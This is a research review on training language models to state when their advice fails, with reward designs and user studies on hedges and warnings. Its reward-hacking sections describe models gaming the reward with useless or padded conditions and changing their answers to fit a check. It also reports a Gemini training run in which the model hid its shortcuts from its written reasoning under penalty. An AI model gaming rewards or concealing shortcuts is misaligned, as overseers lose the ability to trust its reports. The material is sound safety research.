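| Condition | Weight | Stated? |
|---|---|---|
| Blood thinner | 30 | Yes |
| Stomach ulcer | 25 | Yes |
| Kidney disease | 15 | Yes |
| Late pregnancy | 10 | Yes |
| Heart failure | 10 | No |
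| Asthma | 6 | No |
| Chickenpox now | 2 | No |
| Known allergy to ibuprofen | 2 | No |

The weighted recall is 80%. A list with only the bottom four conditions would also have a plain recall of 50%, but its weighted recall would be 20%. The allergy gets a low weight because people who know about it seldom need the warning.

False conditions should be weighted too, by how many people they would wrongly turn away. A false warning that left-handed people shouldn't take ibuprofen would affect roughly one person in ten. The same warning for people who have had chickenpox could put off most of the people ibuprofen suits, because most adults have had it. Unweighted precision counts these two mistakes equally.

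All these figures depend on the reference list, which may be incomplete. If there are 12 conditions but the reference lists only eight, a measured recall of 50% overstates the true recall of 33%. Measured precision can be too low, because a genuine exception that the reference omits counts as false. A reviewer should therefore check unmatched conditions before marking them wrong.

The method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they haven't seen also works for conditions. Suppose one reviewer finds six real conditions and a second, working separately, finds eight, with four on both lists. The second reviewer found two thirds of the first one's conditions. If she also found two thirds of all real conditions, the total is 12. Together the reviewers have found ten, so about two are missing.

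The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. But reviewers tend to miss the same obscure conditions, and two language models trained on much the same text probably do so even more, so the estimated total is too low. No method can count exceptions that nobody has discovered yet, such as an interaction with a drug released last month. An assistant can truthfully say that it has found no other warning on the label, but not that no other exception exists.

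## Training methods and reward design

No published method seems to reward a model for all three parts of this behaviour, which are giving sound advice, naming the circumstances in which the advice fails, and leaving out those that make no difference. Researchers have trained parts of it by rewarding models for honest confidence figures, for admitting which detail in a question changed their answer, and for solving puzzles about rules and exceptions. Nearly all of this work uses questions with a known answer, such as maths problems and multiple-choice tests, so it is weak evidence that the methods would work for advice.

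### Examples and written criteria

The most direct method is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a developer collects good answers and trains the model to imitate them. Pharmacists could write a few thousand replies such as "Take ibuprofen, unless you take a blood thinner", and a model would soon write in the same style. But it might learn only the style and add an "unless" where none is needed, such as in simple recipes, so the examples would have to include plenty of advice that rightly has no conditions.

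Alternatively, the developer can write criteria for each question and have a second model, the *grader*, score answers against them. For the ankle question, the criteria might give three points for naming blood thinners and one for saying what to do about them, and subtract two for a false warning. The developer could adapt the lists of actions that Wu and colleagues built to test medical advice. But the wording of the criteria matters a great deal, and Gringras's scores changed sharply when he used a different grader and scoring guide.

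Both methods require someone to know the exceptions beforehand. The other methods base the reward on whether answers turn out to be right, or on how the model's answer changes when the question changes.

### A reward for honest confidence

Developers usually train models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong guess then costs no more than admitting ignorance, so the model learns to guess confidently. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward to discourage this. In their method, RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), the model gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and earns

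reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared part is called the *Brier score*.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, some algebra gives the average reward as

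average reward = *p*² − (confidence − *p*)²

Under RLCR, a model earns the highest average reward for an answer when its stated confidence equals *p*, the probability that the answer is correct. That reward grows with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Otherwise, a model could do well by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated but useless. Under RLCR, those answers earn 0, while an answer with an honest 50% confidence earns 0.25 on average.

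Damani and colleagues prove that this property holds for scoring rules that reward honest probabilities and have a limited penalty, if the developer gives correctness enough weight. The common logarithmic score lacks it because its penalty has no limit. If that score replaced the squared term, an honest 50% answer would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than a deliberately wrong one.

The team trained a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The table compares the results with those of the untrained model and of ordinary right-or-wrong training. *Calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten groups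 by confidence.

| Measure | Untrained | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error on HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy on six other datasets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on six other datasets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on the kind of question used in training, but lowered accuracy by about one point. On other datasets, it halved the error but left a gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy. In a separate experiment on mathematics, calibration error was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the ordinary reward.

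### Criticisms and successors of RLCR

In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the outputs it produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, argue that this limits RLCR, because the three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. They prove that training pushes a model towards or away from a confidence value in proportion to how often the model already uses that value, so a model that almost never says "30%" barely learns when to say it.

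In their RLCR run with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, calibration error fell during training, but the model got no better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Its confidence mostly moved between a few high values. On a harder set of maths problems, accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. RLCR did better in their final results. Across eight sets of maths problems, the trained model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.9% for the untrained model.

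CalibSFT adds a supervised training stage before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 answers to each question and gives each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 40 of the 50 are right, for example, the right answers get a target of 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.4, so the average across all 50 is still 0.8. It then selects equal numbers of examples for every target value, so that the model practises stating low confidence as much as high. The model learns confidence from both right and wrong answers, but learns reasoning only from the right ones.

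Adding a supervised stage before the reinforcement learning in RLCR reduced calibration error from 14.5 to 8.6 points on mathematics and from 31.2 to 18.2 on other subjects, and accuracy rose slightly. Training a model to state when its advice fails probably requires a similar stage, because reinforcement learning has almost nothing to reward if the model almost never writes conditions such as "unless you take a blood thinner".

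Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, criticise RLCR for lowering accuracy and for leaving models overconfident outside the subject they trained on. In their tests on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.8% with RLCR and 56.9% with the ordinary reward. The gap was larger for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 52.1% with RLCR and 59.5% with the ordinary reward. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B was slightly more accurate with RLCR (65.3% against 64.2%), so the effect on accuracy seems to depend on the model and the set-up.

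Lee and Lee's method trains the model to report a second figure, its confidence in its reasoning. When the answer is right, the model loses reward if the two figures differ. When the answer is wrong, it loses reward for expressing confidence in its reasoning. The method recovered more than half of Llama's lost accuracy and reduced its calibration error outside mathematics from 0.28 to 0.19. Reporting confidence in the reasoning is a step towards saying what might be wrong, since a model could be confident in the facts but not in the inference from them. But a user still can't tell from the figure whether the advice fails for them.

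### Scoring conditions instead of a single figure

RLCR's score could be extended to failure conditions. The following illustration uses invented numbers, and no one has tested the method. The model gives its advice, names a condition under which the advice would fail, and states two confidence figures, one for users who meet the condition and one for everyone else. The developer then draws a user from a set of cases with known right answers, checks which group the user belongs to, and scores the figure for that group.

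In the original ibuprofen example, the advice is right for 98% of ordinary users and 20% of exceptional ones, and one user in ten is exceptional. For an honest figure *p*, the average squared error is *p* × (1 − *p*). With one calibrated figure for everybody, it is

0.902 × 0.098 = 0.088

and with separate figures for the two groups it is

0.9 × (0.98 × 0.02) + 0.1 × (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.018 + 0.016 = 0.034.

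Stating the condition therefore earns the model an extra 0.055 (before rounding), although the advice is the same and is right just as often. For any condition with honest figures, the gain is

gain = *s* × (1 − *s*) × *d*²

where *s* is the share of users the condition covers and *d* is the difference it makes to how often the advice is right. If the condition is irrelevant, *d* is zero and so is the gain.

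| What the model states | Share of users covered | How often the advice is right, with and without the condition | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real exceptions | 10% | 20% and 98% | +0.055 |
| Left-handedness, with honest figures | 10% | 90.2% and 90.2% | 0 |
| Left-handedness, claiming 20% and 98% | 10% | 90.2% and 90.2% | −0.055 |
| A rare, severe interaction | 0.1% | 20% and 98% | +0.0006 |

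An invented exception lowers the score as much as a real one of the same size raises it. But the model loses no points for listing an irrelevant condition, such as left-handedness, if it says that the condition makes no difference. To keep the list short, the developer would have to deduct a little for each condition.

The rare interaction in the last row matters just as much to the people it affects, but mentioning it earns about a ninetieth as much reward as mentioning the common exceptions, because it affects only one user in 1,000. Even a deduction of 0.001 per condition would teach the model to leave it out. Training on randomly drawn users makes this worse, since a sample of 20,000 would include only about 20 with the interaction.

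The developer can correct this by multiplying each squared error by the harm that wrong advice would do to that user. If a mistake harms people with the interaction 1,000 times as much, the gain rises from 0.0006 to about 0.30. The weight must depend on the user's circumstances and not on whether the advice turned out right, or the assistant would no longer get the highest reward by giving honest figures.

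Weighting would push a model that hasn't found the exception to sound doubtful to everyone, because the single confidence figure that scores best falls from 98% to 59%. The developer could also ask for an overall figure and score it without weights. Training would still require cases with known right answers, which are plentiful for drug interactions and scarce for career changes.

### Rewarding a model for naming what changed its answer

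A developer can check whether a condition the model states matches its own behaviour, even when nobody knows the right answer. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, turned a test of this kind into a reward. They inserted a word or phrase into a question to see whether the model's answer changed. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says he wants to be helpful. When the text says that he "secretly" stayed late, the model says he wants to take credit. An honest explanation of the second answer should mention the secrecy.

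The explanation earned 1 if it mentioned the inserted phrase exactly when that phrase had changed the answer:

| | Explanation mentions the phrase | Explanation leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase changed the answer | 1 | 0 |
| The phrase made no difference | 0 | 1 |

The team made the two rows equally common, so a model that always mentioned the phrase, or never did, would average only 0.5. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, inserting either a random word or an opinion such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

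They also tried supervised training, in which the model learned to answer yes or no when asked whether the phrase had changed its decision. The table shows the correlation between the model's reports and what really changed its answers, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Training and test | Inserted phrase | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, yes-or-no question | Random word | 0.537 | 0.552 |
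| Supervised, yes-or-no question | Opinion | 0.664 | 0.607 |
| Reinforcement learning, explanation | Random word | 0.536 | 0.404 |
| Reinforcement learning, explanation | Opinion | 0.664 | 0.607 |

Before the supervised training, the models' yes-or-no answers had a correlation of about 0.1 or less. The two rows for opinions come from different tests but are identical to three decimal places. This may be a mistake in the paper, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

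The supervised models could detect an influence but didn't disclose it. When asked to explain their answers, they often gave generic explanations, such as that the word had made no difference. An assistant could fail in the same way if it answered correctly when someone asked whether blood thinners matter but never mentioned them unprompted. It would need to be trained to disclose such facts as well as to know them.

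The skill carried over to new sets of questions but hardly to a new kind of influence. After training on random words, Llama scored only 0.178 on opinions. It showed no transfer from opinions to random words, and Qwen showed none in either direction. A model that has learned to disclose drug interactions might therefore still omit exceptions when it gives advice about a lease.

This reward applies to a fact already in the question, but a failure condition involves a fact the user hasn't mentioned. To adapt the reward, a developer could run a counterfactual retest, asking the question again with an added fact such as "I take warfarin", and reward the *original* answer for naming that fact if and only if it changes the advice. The developer would also need outside evidence that the fact should change the advice, because a false condition can pass the retest.

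### Explanations that predict the next answer

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a broader kind of honesty in much larger models. Their method, CST, trains the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It works in five steps:

1. Write two versions of a question, for example with and without the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X".
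2. Have the model answer both.
3. Give a second model, the *simulator*, the reasoning and answer from one version, and ask it to predict the answer to the other.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the trained model rewrite its reasoning until the simulator gets it right.
5. Train the model towards the reasoning that led to correct predictions and away from the reasoning that didn't.

In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. The model agrees, though it would have said she was wrong if she hadn't given her opinion. Before training, the model presents this answer in its reasoning as its own judgement. After training, it explains in its reasoning why eating the doughnut was wrong, then writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective".

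Before CST, a monitor reading the models' reasoning on one set of questions caught 12% of the cases where a hint had changed the answer. After CST, it caught 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Asking the models to reason faithfully, or to reason more, worked much less well. On a score that combines catching influences with avoiding false alarms, CST beat the best of these alternatives by 25 points for one model and 35 for the other. It typically changed the models' accuracy by only a point or two.

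Two other results are less encouraging for failure conditions. Hase and Potts also tried ordinary changes to the question, such as asking about a different mineral or replacing "most" with "least". These are closer to changing a fact about a user, but the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and it didn't improve on a test of general knowledge. Separate training on hints *against* an answer also did little, raising the combined score from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for hints in favour. A failure condition is a reason against the advice, so training may help less with it too, although these hints were artificial, such as a fake programming comment marking an option as incorrect.

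Rewriting poor reasoning was more efficient than pure reinforcement learning, which relies on the model producing good reasoning by chance. Rewriting reached a combined score of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten. It also worked better on unfamiliar hints (81% against about 67%) and left the reasoning about as long as before, while reinforcement learning lengthened it from 137 words to 187. Rewriting succeeded nearly every time for the hints, but only 70–80% of the time for ordinary changes to a question, even after ten attempts. A developer could apply the same method to advice by having the model rewrite an answer that omits a known exception, then training on the rewritten version.

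### Practice with rules and exceptions

A model could also be trained on problems where a program can determine exactly which exceptions apply. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) presents an environment of such problems, built from invented sets of facts, rules, exceptions and priorities. A conventional program works out which conclusions hold, so it can score any answer automatically. In six of the 12 tasks, the model analyses a set of rules, for example by finding what defeats a conclusion. In the other six, it changes the set, for example by adding something that defeats a previously sound conclusion.

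The team trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, and tested it on new problems:

| Problems solved completely | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 tasks | 20.4% | 53.3% |
| Changing the rules (6 tasks) | 24.4% | 80.0% |
| Analysing the rules (6 tasks) | 16.4% | 26.6% |

After training, the model could invent a defeater, an added statement that undermines a given conclusion, about nine times in ten. This resembles writing a failure condition, except that the statement does not have to be true. A model with only this skill could write a convincing exception to almost any advice. Judging which exceptions really apply is closer to the analysis tasks, which improved much less.

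The trained model improved by one to two points on three other tests of reasoning with exceptions and stayed level on two more. On one of the tests where it stayed level, it almost never revised a conclusion when new evidence called for it, before or after training. On a set of 440 yes-or-no questions about everyday reasoning with exceptions, its score fell by 2 points overall and by 6.7 points on one type of question. Skill with explicit rules therefore doesn't reliably carry over to exceptions in ordinary language.

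One task also supports Wang and colleagues' point about outputs that a model never produces. In one version of the task, the model had to add a particular kind of priority between facts. It earned a reward in only 1 of 2,480 training attempts, and it solved none of these problems in the tests before or after training.

### How a model could game the reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce whatever outputs score highly, including ones the developer would reject. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and a reward for stating when advice fails can be hacked in several ways.

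The most obvious problem is that the model may list too many conditions. If it gains something for each true condition and loses little for each false one, it is likely to list every condition it can. A small deduction per condition discourages this, as does an upper limit on length. In some of ArgGYM's tasks, the program rejects an answer more than twice as long as the shortest known solution. Too large a deduction makes the model list too few conditions. Cheah and colleagues found that their models wrote shorter explanations after training, especially when they detected no influence, which reduced the risk of a false mention but gave readers less context.

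A model can also state conditions that are true but useless, such as "this advice fails if ibuprofen is unsuitable for you", which can never be wrong. Under the conditional score illustrated above, this condition would score higher than the genuine exceptions because it perfectly separates the people who should take ibuprofen from those who shouldn't. It would reduce the squared error to zero, a gain of 0.088 instead of 0.055. To prevent this, the developer could give a second model the condition and the facts that a user knows about themselves, and have it decide whether the condition applies before it sees the right answer. The second model could decide this for "you take a blood thinner" but not for "ibuprofen is unsuitable for you".

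The hardest problem to spot is a model changing its advice to fit the conditions it states. A model rewarded whenever a condition it names passes a retest can earn that reward in two ways. It can find conditions that already affect its advice, or it can name any condition and then change its advice whenever a user meets it, which makes the advice worse. Something similar may have inflated Cheah and colleagues' results. Before training, they recorded which phrases changed the model's answers, and they did not update the record as the model changed. They warn that the trained model's decisions may have drifted towards the original record, which would raise the score without making the explanations more honest.

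As a partial safeguard in CST, Hase and Potts mixed the model's existing answers to the altered questions into the training data, to keep those answers stable while the reasoning changed. Even so, on two of the four datasets where they tried ordinary changes to a question, predictions improved because the model's answers had become more predictable, not because its reasoning was more informative to the simulator. Keeping answers stable also preserves wrong ones. If a model recommends ibuprofen to people with kidney disease, the developer would also have to reward correct advice on the altered questions to change that answer.

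Checking advice against right answers doesn't fully solve the problem, because the conditional score slightly favours advice that fails predictably. For a model with honest figures, the average reward is the average of *p*² across the groups. Compare two invented pieces of advice:

| | Right for | Average reward | Wrong per 1,000 if users ignore the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice A | 90% of everyone, with no condition that separates the rest | 0.90² = 0.81 | 100 |
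| Advice B | All of the 85% who don't meet a stated condition, and none of the 15% who do | 0.85 × 1² + 0.15 × 0² = 0.85 | 150 |

Advice B gets the higher score. If everyone in the 15% notices the condition and doesn't follow the advice, B may well be better, since it harms none of them. If they ignore the condition, B misleads 50% more people than A. The right reward therefore depends on how people use the conditions, which a developer can't learn from the model alone.

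### Keeping honesty apart from the penalty

A reward can also make a model less open about its faults. According to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google discovered this when it accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of earning the reward without doing the task properly.

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned,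 there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

This was one small run and not part of any product, but the same thing could easily happen with failure conditions. If a rater marks an answer down for admitting that ibuprofen is wrong for some people, the model can avoid the penalty by leaving out the warning, though ibuprofen is still wrong for those people. Reward models that score direct answers higher may already encourage such omissions to some extent.

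OpenAI has tried scoring honesty separately from the quality of the answer. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025) describes a model that answers a request and then writes a "confession", which reports whether the answer followed its instructions and where it fell short. A grader scored the confession only for honesty, and that score did not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a task could therefore keep the reward for its answer and earn more by admitting the cheating. The paper reports that the model often confessed when its main answer was dishonest or incomplete, and that training modestly improved the honesty of its confessions.

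An assistant could write a separate report on its advice, listing the circumstances in which the advice would fail. A grader would check that the listed conditions were real and that no important ones were missing, and the report's score would not affect the reward for the advice. Raters who like short answers would never score the report, so they couldn't push the model into hiding what it knew.

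The comparison with confessions is limited because a model that has cheated may have a record of it in its own reasoning, while a model that has never connected ibuprofen with blood thinners can't disclose the risk of combining them. A separate reward can encourage disclosure, but knowledge of the exceptions has to come from better training data, a search of the drug label or the conditional score. The developer also has to move the serious conditions from the report into the answer that the user reads, where the preference for short answers applies again.

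## Whether people notice and use stated conditions

An assistant that has found a real exception and put it in its answer still depends on the user to do the rest. Someone on a blood thinner has to read the sentence about blood thinners, understand that they shouldn't take ibuprofen without asking first, recognise that their own pills are blood thinners, and then leave the ibuprofen in the cupboard. Each step loses some people. With invented figures, the result for 100 such users might look like this:

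| Step | Share who manage it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Read the condition | 80% | 80 |
| Understand it | 90% | 72 |
| Recognise that it applies to them | 75% | 54 |
| Act on it | 67% | 36 |

No single step fails badly, but the warning protects only 36 of the 100. The earlier rule for choosing conditions combined all four steps into one figure, uptake. Researchers have mostly tested one or two steps at a time, and they have studied hedges more often than failure conditions.

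### Whether people look

People check answers less than they say they do. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine that linked to its sources. They opened a link for about a third of the answers but said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for about two thirds. Some may have read only the titles of the links. One participant assumed an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it.

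*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites another experiment in which people opened sources only 22–28% of the time. In the paper's own test, 208 people saw an AI's verdict on a factual claim and could open the evidence in boxes on the same page. They then chose between using the verdict and doing more research. Participants named the evidence as the most useful information on the page, whatever else it contained, but they used it less when the page also had a written explanation. An exception that appears only in a linked drug label will therefore reach few readers, and readers may make less use of even one on the same page if a fluent explanation of why the advice is good appears with it.

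Users also differ in how much they check. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that some participants checked every answer from a chatbot because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for it, while others never saw a need to check. Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm tone, so a friendly assistant may need to make its warnings more prominent.

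Evidence on disclaimers is mixed. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 400 people answered law school admission questions and estimated numbers from images. The experiment compared a permanent disclaimer with two other methods, highlighting the words the model was unsure of and implying the answer without stating it. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in a summary in *PaperTrail*, say the disclaimer could be effective. The other two methods led people to follow fewer wrong answers, but often took more time and didn't reliably help them tell good advice from bad.

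Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, found that moving a disclaimer or putting it in bold made no significant difference to how much people said it influenced them. The study was exploratory and had 52 participants. Its measure also looks unreliable, because people rated the influence of a disclaimer that wasn't there at an average of 3.12 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.40 for a bold one. Some participants took disclaimers as a sign of honesty and trusted the AI more because of them.

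### What hedges do to people's decisions

*Over-reliance* means following wrong advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting correct advice. A good warning reduces over-reliance without adding much under-reliance.

Kim and colleagues measured whether people notice and use hedges in an AI's answers. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no questions that few laypeople could answer unaided. The AI's answers, adapted from those of a real search assistant, were right for four questions and wrong for four. One group saw the answers without hedges. In two other groups, half the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but…"). A fourth group had no AI.

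| Participants' accuracy | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| When the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| When the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges significantly improved people's overall accuracy, but impersonal hedges did not. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw first-person hedges still did much worse than people who had no AI.

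The benefit did not come from telling people which answers were wrong, because Kim and colleagues chose the answers to hedge at random. The hedges mainly made people more suspicious of an AI that deserved suspicion. For a more accurate AI, the same suspicion could do harm. Within the impersonal group, a hedge raised accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right. If these effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, the gain and the loss would cancel out when

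15.2 × (share of wrong answers) = 11.7 × (share of right answers),

which happens when the AI is right about 57% of the time. For first-person hedges, the figure is roughly 70%. Above those levels, random hedges would mislead more people than they helped. "Unless you take a blood thinner" largely avoids this problem, because it gives everyone else no reason to reject the advice.

Most people seem to understand roughly what a hedge means. When Kim and colleagues asked the 186 people who had seen hedges why the AI expressed uncertainty, 102 said it had been unable to answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few gave reasons that would make a warning easy to dismiss, such as that the AI was avoiding blame or that its makers required it to add a caveat to medical advice. A reader could similarly dismiss "ask a pharmacist if you take a blood thinner" as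 legal boilerplate.

People also respond to small differences in wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer introduced by various phrases:

| Phrase before the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
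| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |

Liu and Cohan found that a model's different hedges indicate similar levels of confidence, so the wording may lead readers to treat two answers very differently when the model was about equally sure of both.

A developer can also lose users if its system hedges. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people's willingness to use the system was 3.25 out of 5 when it didn't hedge and 2.91 when it hedged in the first person, although first-person hedges helped them most.

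### How users reply in real conversations

The people in these experiments were answering someone else's questions, but Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied users who had their own. They paired 489,283 assistant answers from two public collections of conversations with the user's next message. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model sorted the replies into accepting the answer, checking it ("Are you sure?") and challenging it ("The notice says Monday"). Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers.

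Biswas and Lin then looked for features of the answers that were associated with more checking or challenging. They adjusted for topic, model, and the answer's length and place in the conversation. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Feature of the answer | Checking, relative to accepting | Challenging, relative to accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain wording | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
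| Stated conditions or limits | 1.47 | 1.67 |

For example, if 10 users check an answer for every 100 who accept it, a ratio of 1.47 would mean that about 15 check it for every 100 who accept it. Biswas and Lin call the last feature a "disclaimer", but they define it as conditions or limitations on the response, so it includes failure conditions and scope limits as well as standard warnings.

The pattern suggests, but doesn't prove, that stated limits make people question an answer more than hedges do. Models may state more limits when their answers are weak, and users may be reacting to the weakness. The measure also misses the cases where a condition works best. A user who reads the blood thinner warning, knows it doesn't apply and moves on is counted as accepting the answer, just like a user who never read the warning. A user who reads it and puts the ibuprofen back may not reply at all,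 and Biswas and Lin left out answers without a reply.

The wording of an answer poorly predicted how the user would respond. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictions based on the answer's features scored 0.55, and those based on the topic, the type of request and the stage of the conversation scored 0.59. Scepticism was concentrated in some conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the answers. This fits the finding in *The Decision to Verify* that some people check everything and others nothing.

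### Telling people where the AI goes wrong

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested warnings that were more specific than hedges. They had 225 people do one of three tasks, which were to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. A third of the people worked alone, a third saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers along with a warning on the kinds of case where the AI did badly. The AI was a simulation, so the team could set its accuracy:

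| Type of case | Number of cases | AI's accuracy | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 95% | No |
| First weak group (for example, very short reviews) | 5 | 40% | Yes |
| Second weak group (for example, reviews with more than three exclamation marks) | 5 | 20% | Yes |

In the review and bird tasks, people with the AI and the warnings were significantly more accurate than people working alone. In the satellite image task they weren't, probably because people working alone were already right about 90% of the time. The warnings didn't significantly raise overall accuracy in any task compared with giving people the AI without warnings.

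The warnings clearly helped people correct the AI in only one of the six weak groups, a pair of similar woodpecker species. People working alone could tell the two species apart, but the AI's wrong answers misled people unless they also saw a warning.

The reviews show that a reader can understand a warning and still not use it. Each review was either genuine or fake, so where the AI was right only 20% of the time, people could have been right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite answer. The warning gave them the 20% figure, but they did no better on those reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. A good contraindication avoids this problem by including an instruction, such as "ask a pharmacist first".

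Participants also never had to work out whether a warning applied, because they saw warnings only in cases where they did. An assistant that doesn't know what pills a user takes can't select its warnings this way. Someone who takes apixaban may read "unless you take a blood thinner" and follow the advice anyway, because they don't know that apixaban is one. Adding examples ("such as warfarin or apixaban") should help, although someone on a different blood thinner might then conclude that the warning doesn't apply to them.

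### When an incomplete list reassures people

Cabrera and colleagues also report that, unexpectedly, people given warnings relied more on the AI in the 20 ordinary cases that had none. The published confidence intervals imply that on ordinary reviews, the AI improved accuracy by about 14 percentage points in the group without warnings and 21 in the group with them. On satellite images, the gains were about 5 and 6 points. The team didn't report a significant difference between the two AI groups on these cases, so the effect may be small or due to chance.

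If it is real, it helped in this experiment because the AI was 95% accurate wherever there was no warning. Users of a real assistant have no such guarantee. Someone who reads four exceptions to the ibuprofen advice and finds that none applies may well conclude that the drug is safe for them. If a fifth exception that the assistant missed does apply, the list has made them less careful.

In an invented example, 100 people each have a condition that makes ibuprofen wrong for them. If the assistant states no exceptions, 30 ask a pharmacist out of general caution and 70 take the drug. If it lists exceptions, 80% of the people whose condition is on the list hold off. The rest of the 100 assume the list is complete, and only 10% of them ask a pharmacist.

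| People whose condition is on the list | Listed, but take the drug | Unlisted, and take the drug | Total who take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list given | | | 70 |
| 80 | 16 | 18 | 34 |
| 50 | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| 20 | 4 | 72 | 76 |

With these numbers, a list is worse than no list if it covers fewer than about 29 of the 100 people. Even the best list in the table leaves people with unlisted conditions worse off, because 90% of them take the drug, compared with 70% when there is no list. If the missing conditions are the most dangerous, a list has to cover more people before it does any good overall.

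Cabrera and colleagues warned people about every weak group, so they didn't test an incomplete list. With an incomplete list, readers may assume that anything not listed is safe. The same risk arises when an assistant that always looks for exceptions states none, because its search may have missed some. An assistant can say what it searched ("these are the main warnings on the label, which has others"), but readers may skip such a general caution.

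### Reasons against the advice

An assistant can also argue against its own recommendation. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this in *Adjust for Trust* with members of the public answering science questions and doctors diagnosing synthetic patients. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each, they gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. Before the next problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

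When doctors disagreed with the AI, their trust in it strongly affected what they did. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The team wrote *counter-explanations*, which gave one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. Many stated failure conditions, meaning specific circumstances in which the answer would be wrong, but they also included hedges and alternative answers. One group saw a counter-explanation only when their trust was above 8, another saw one every time, and a third never saw one.

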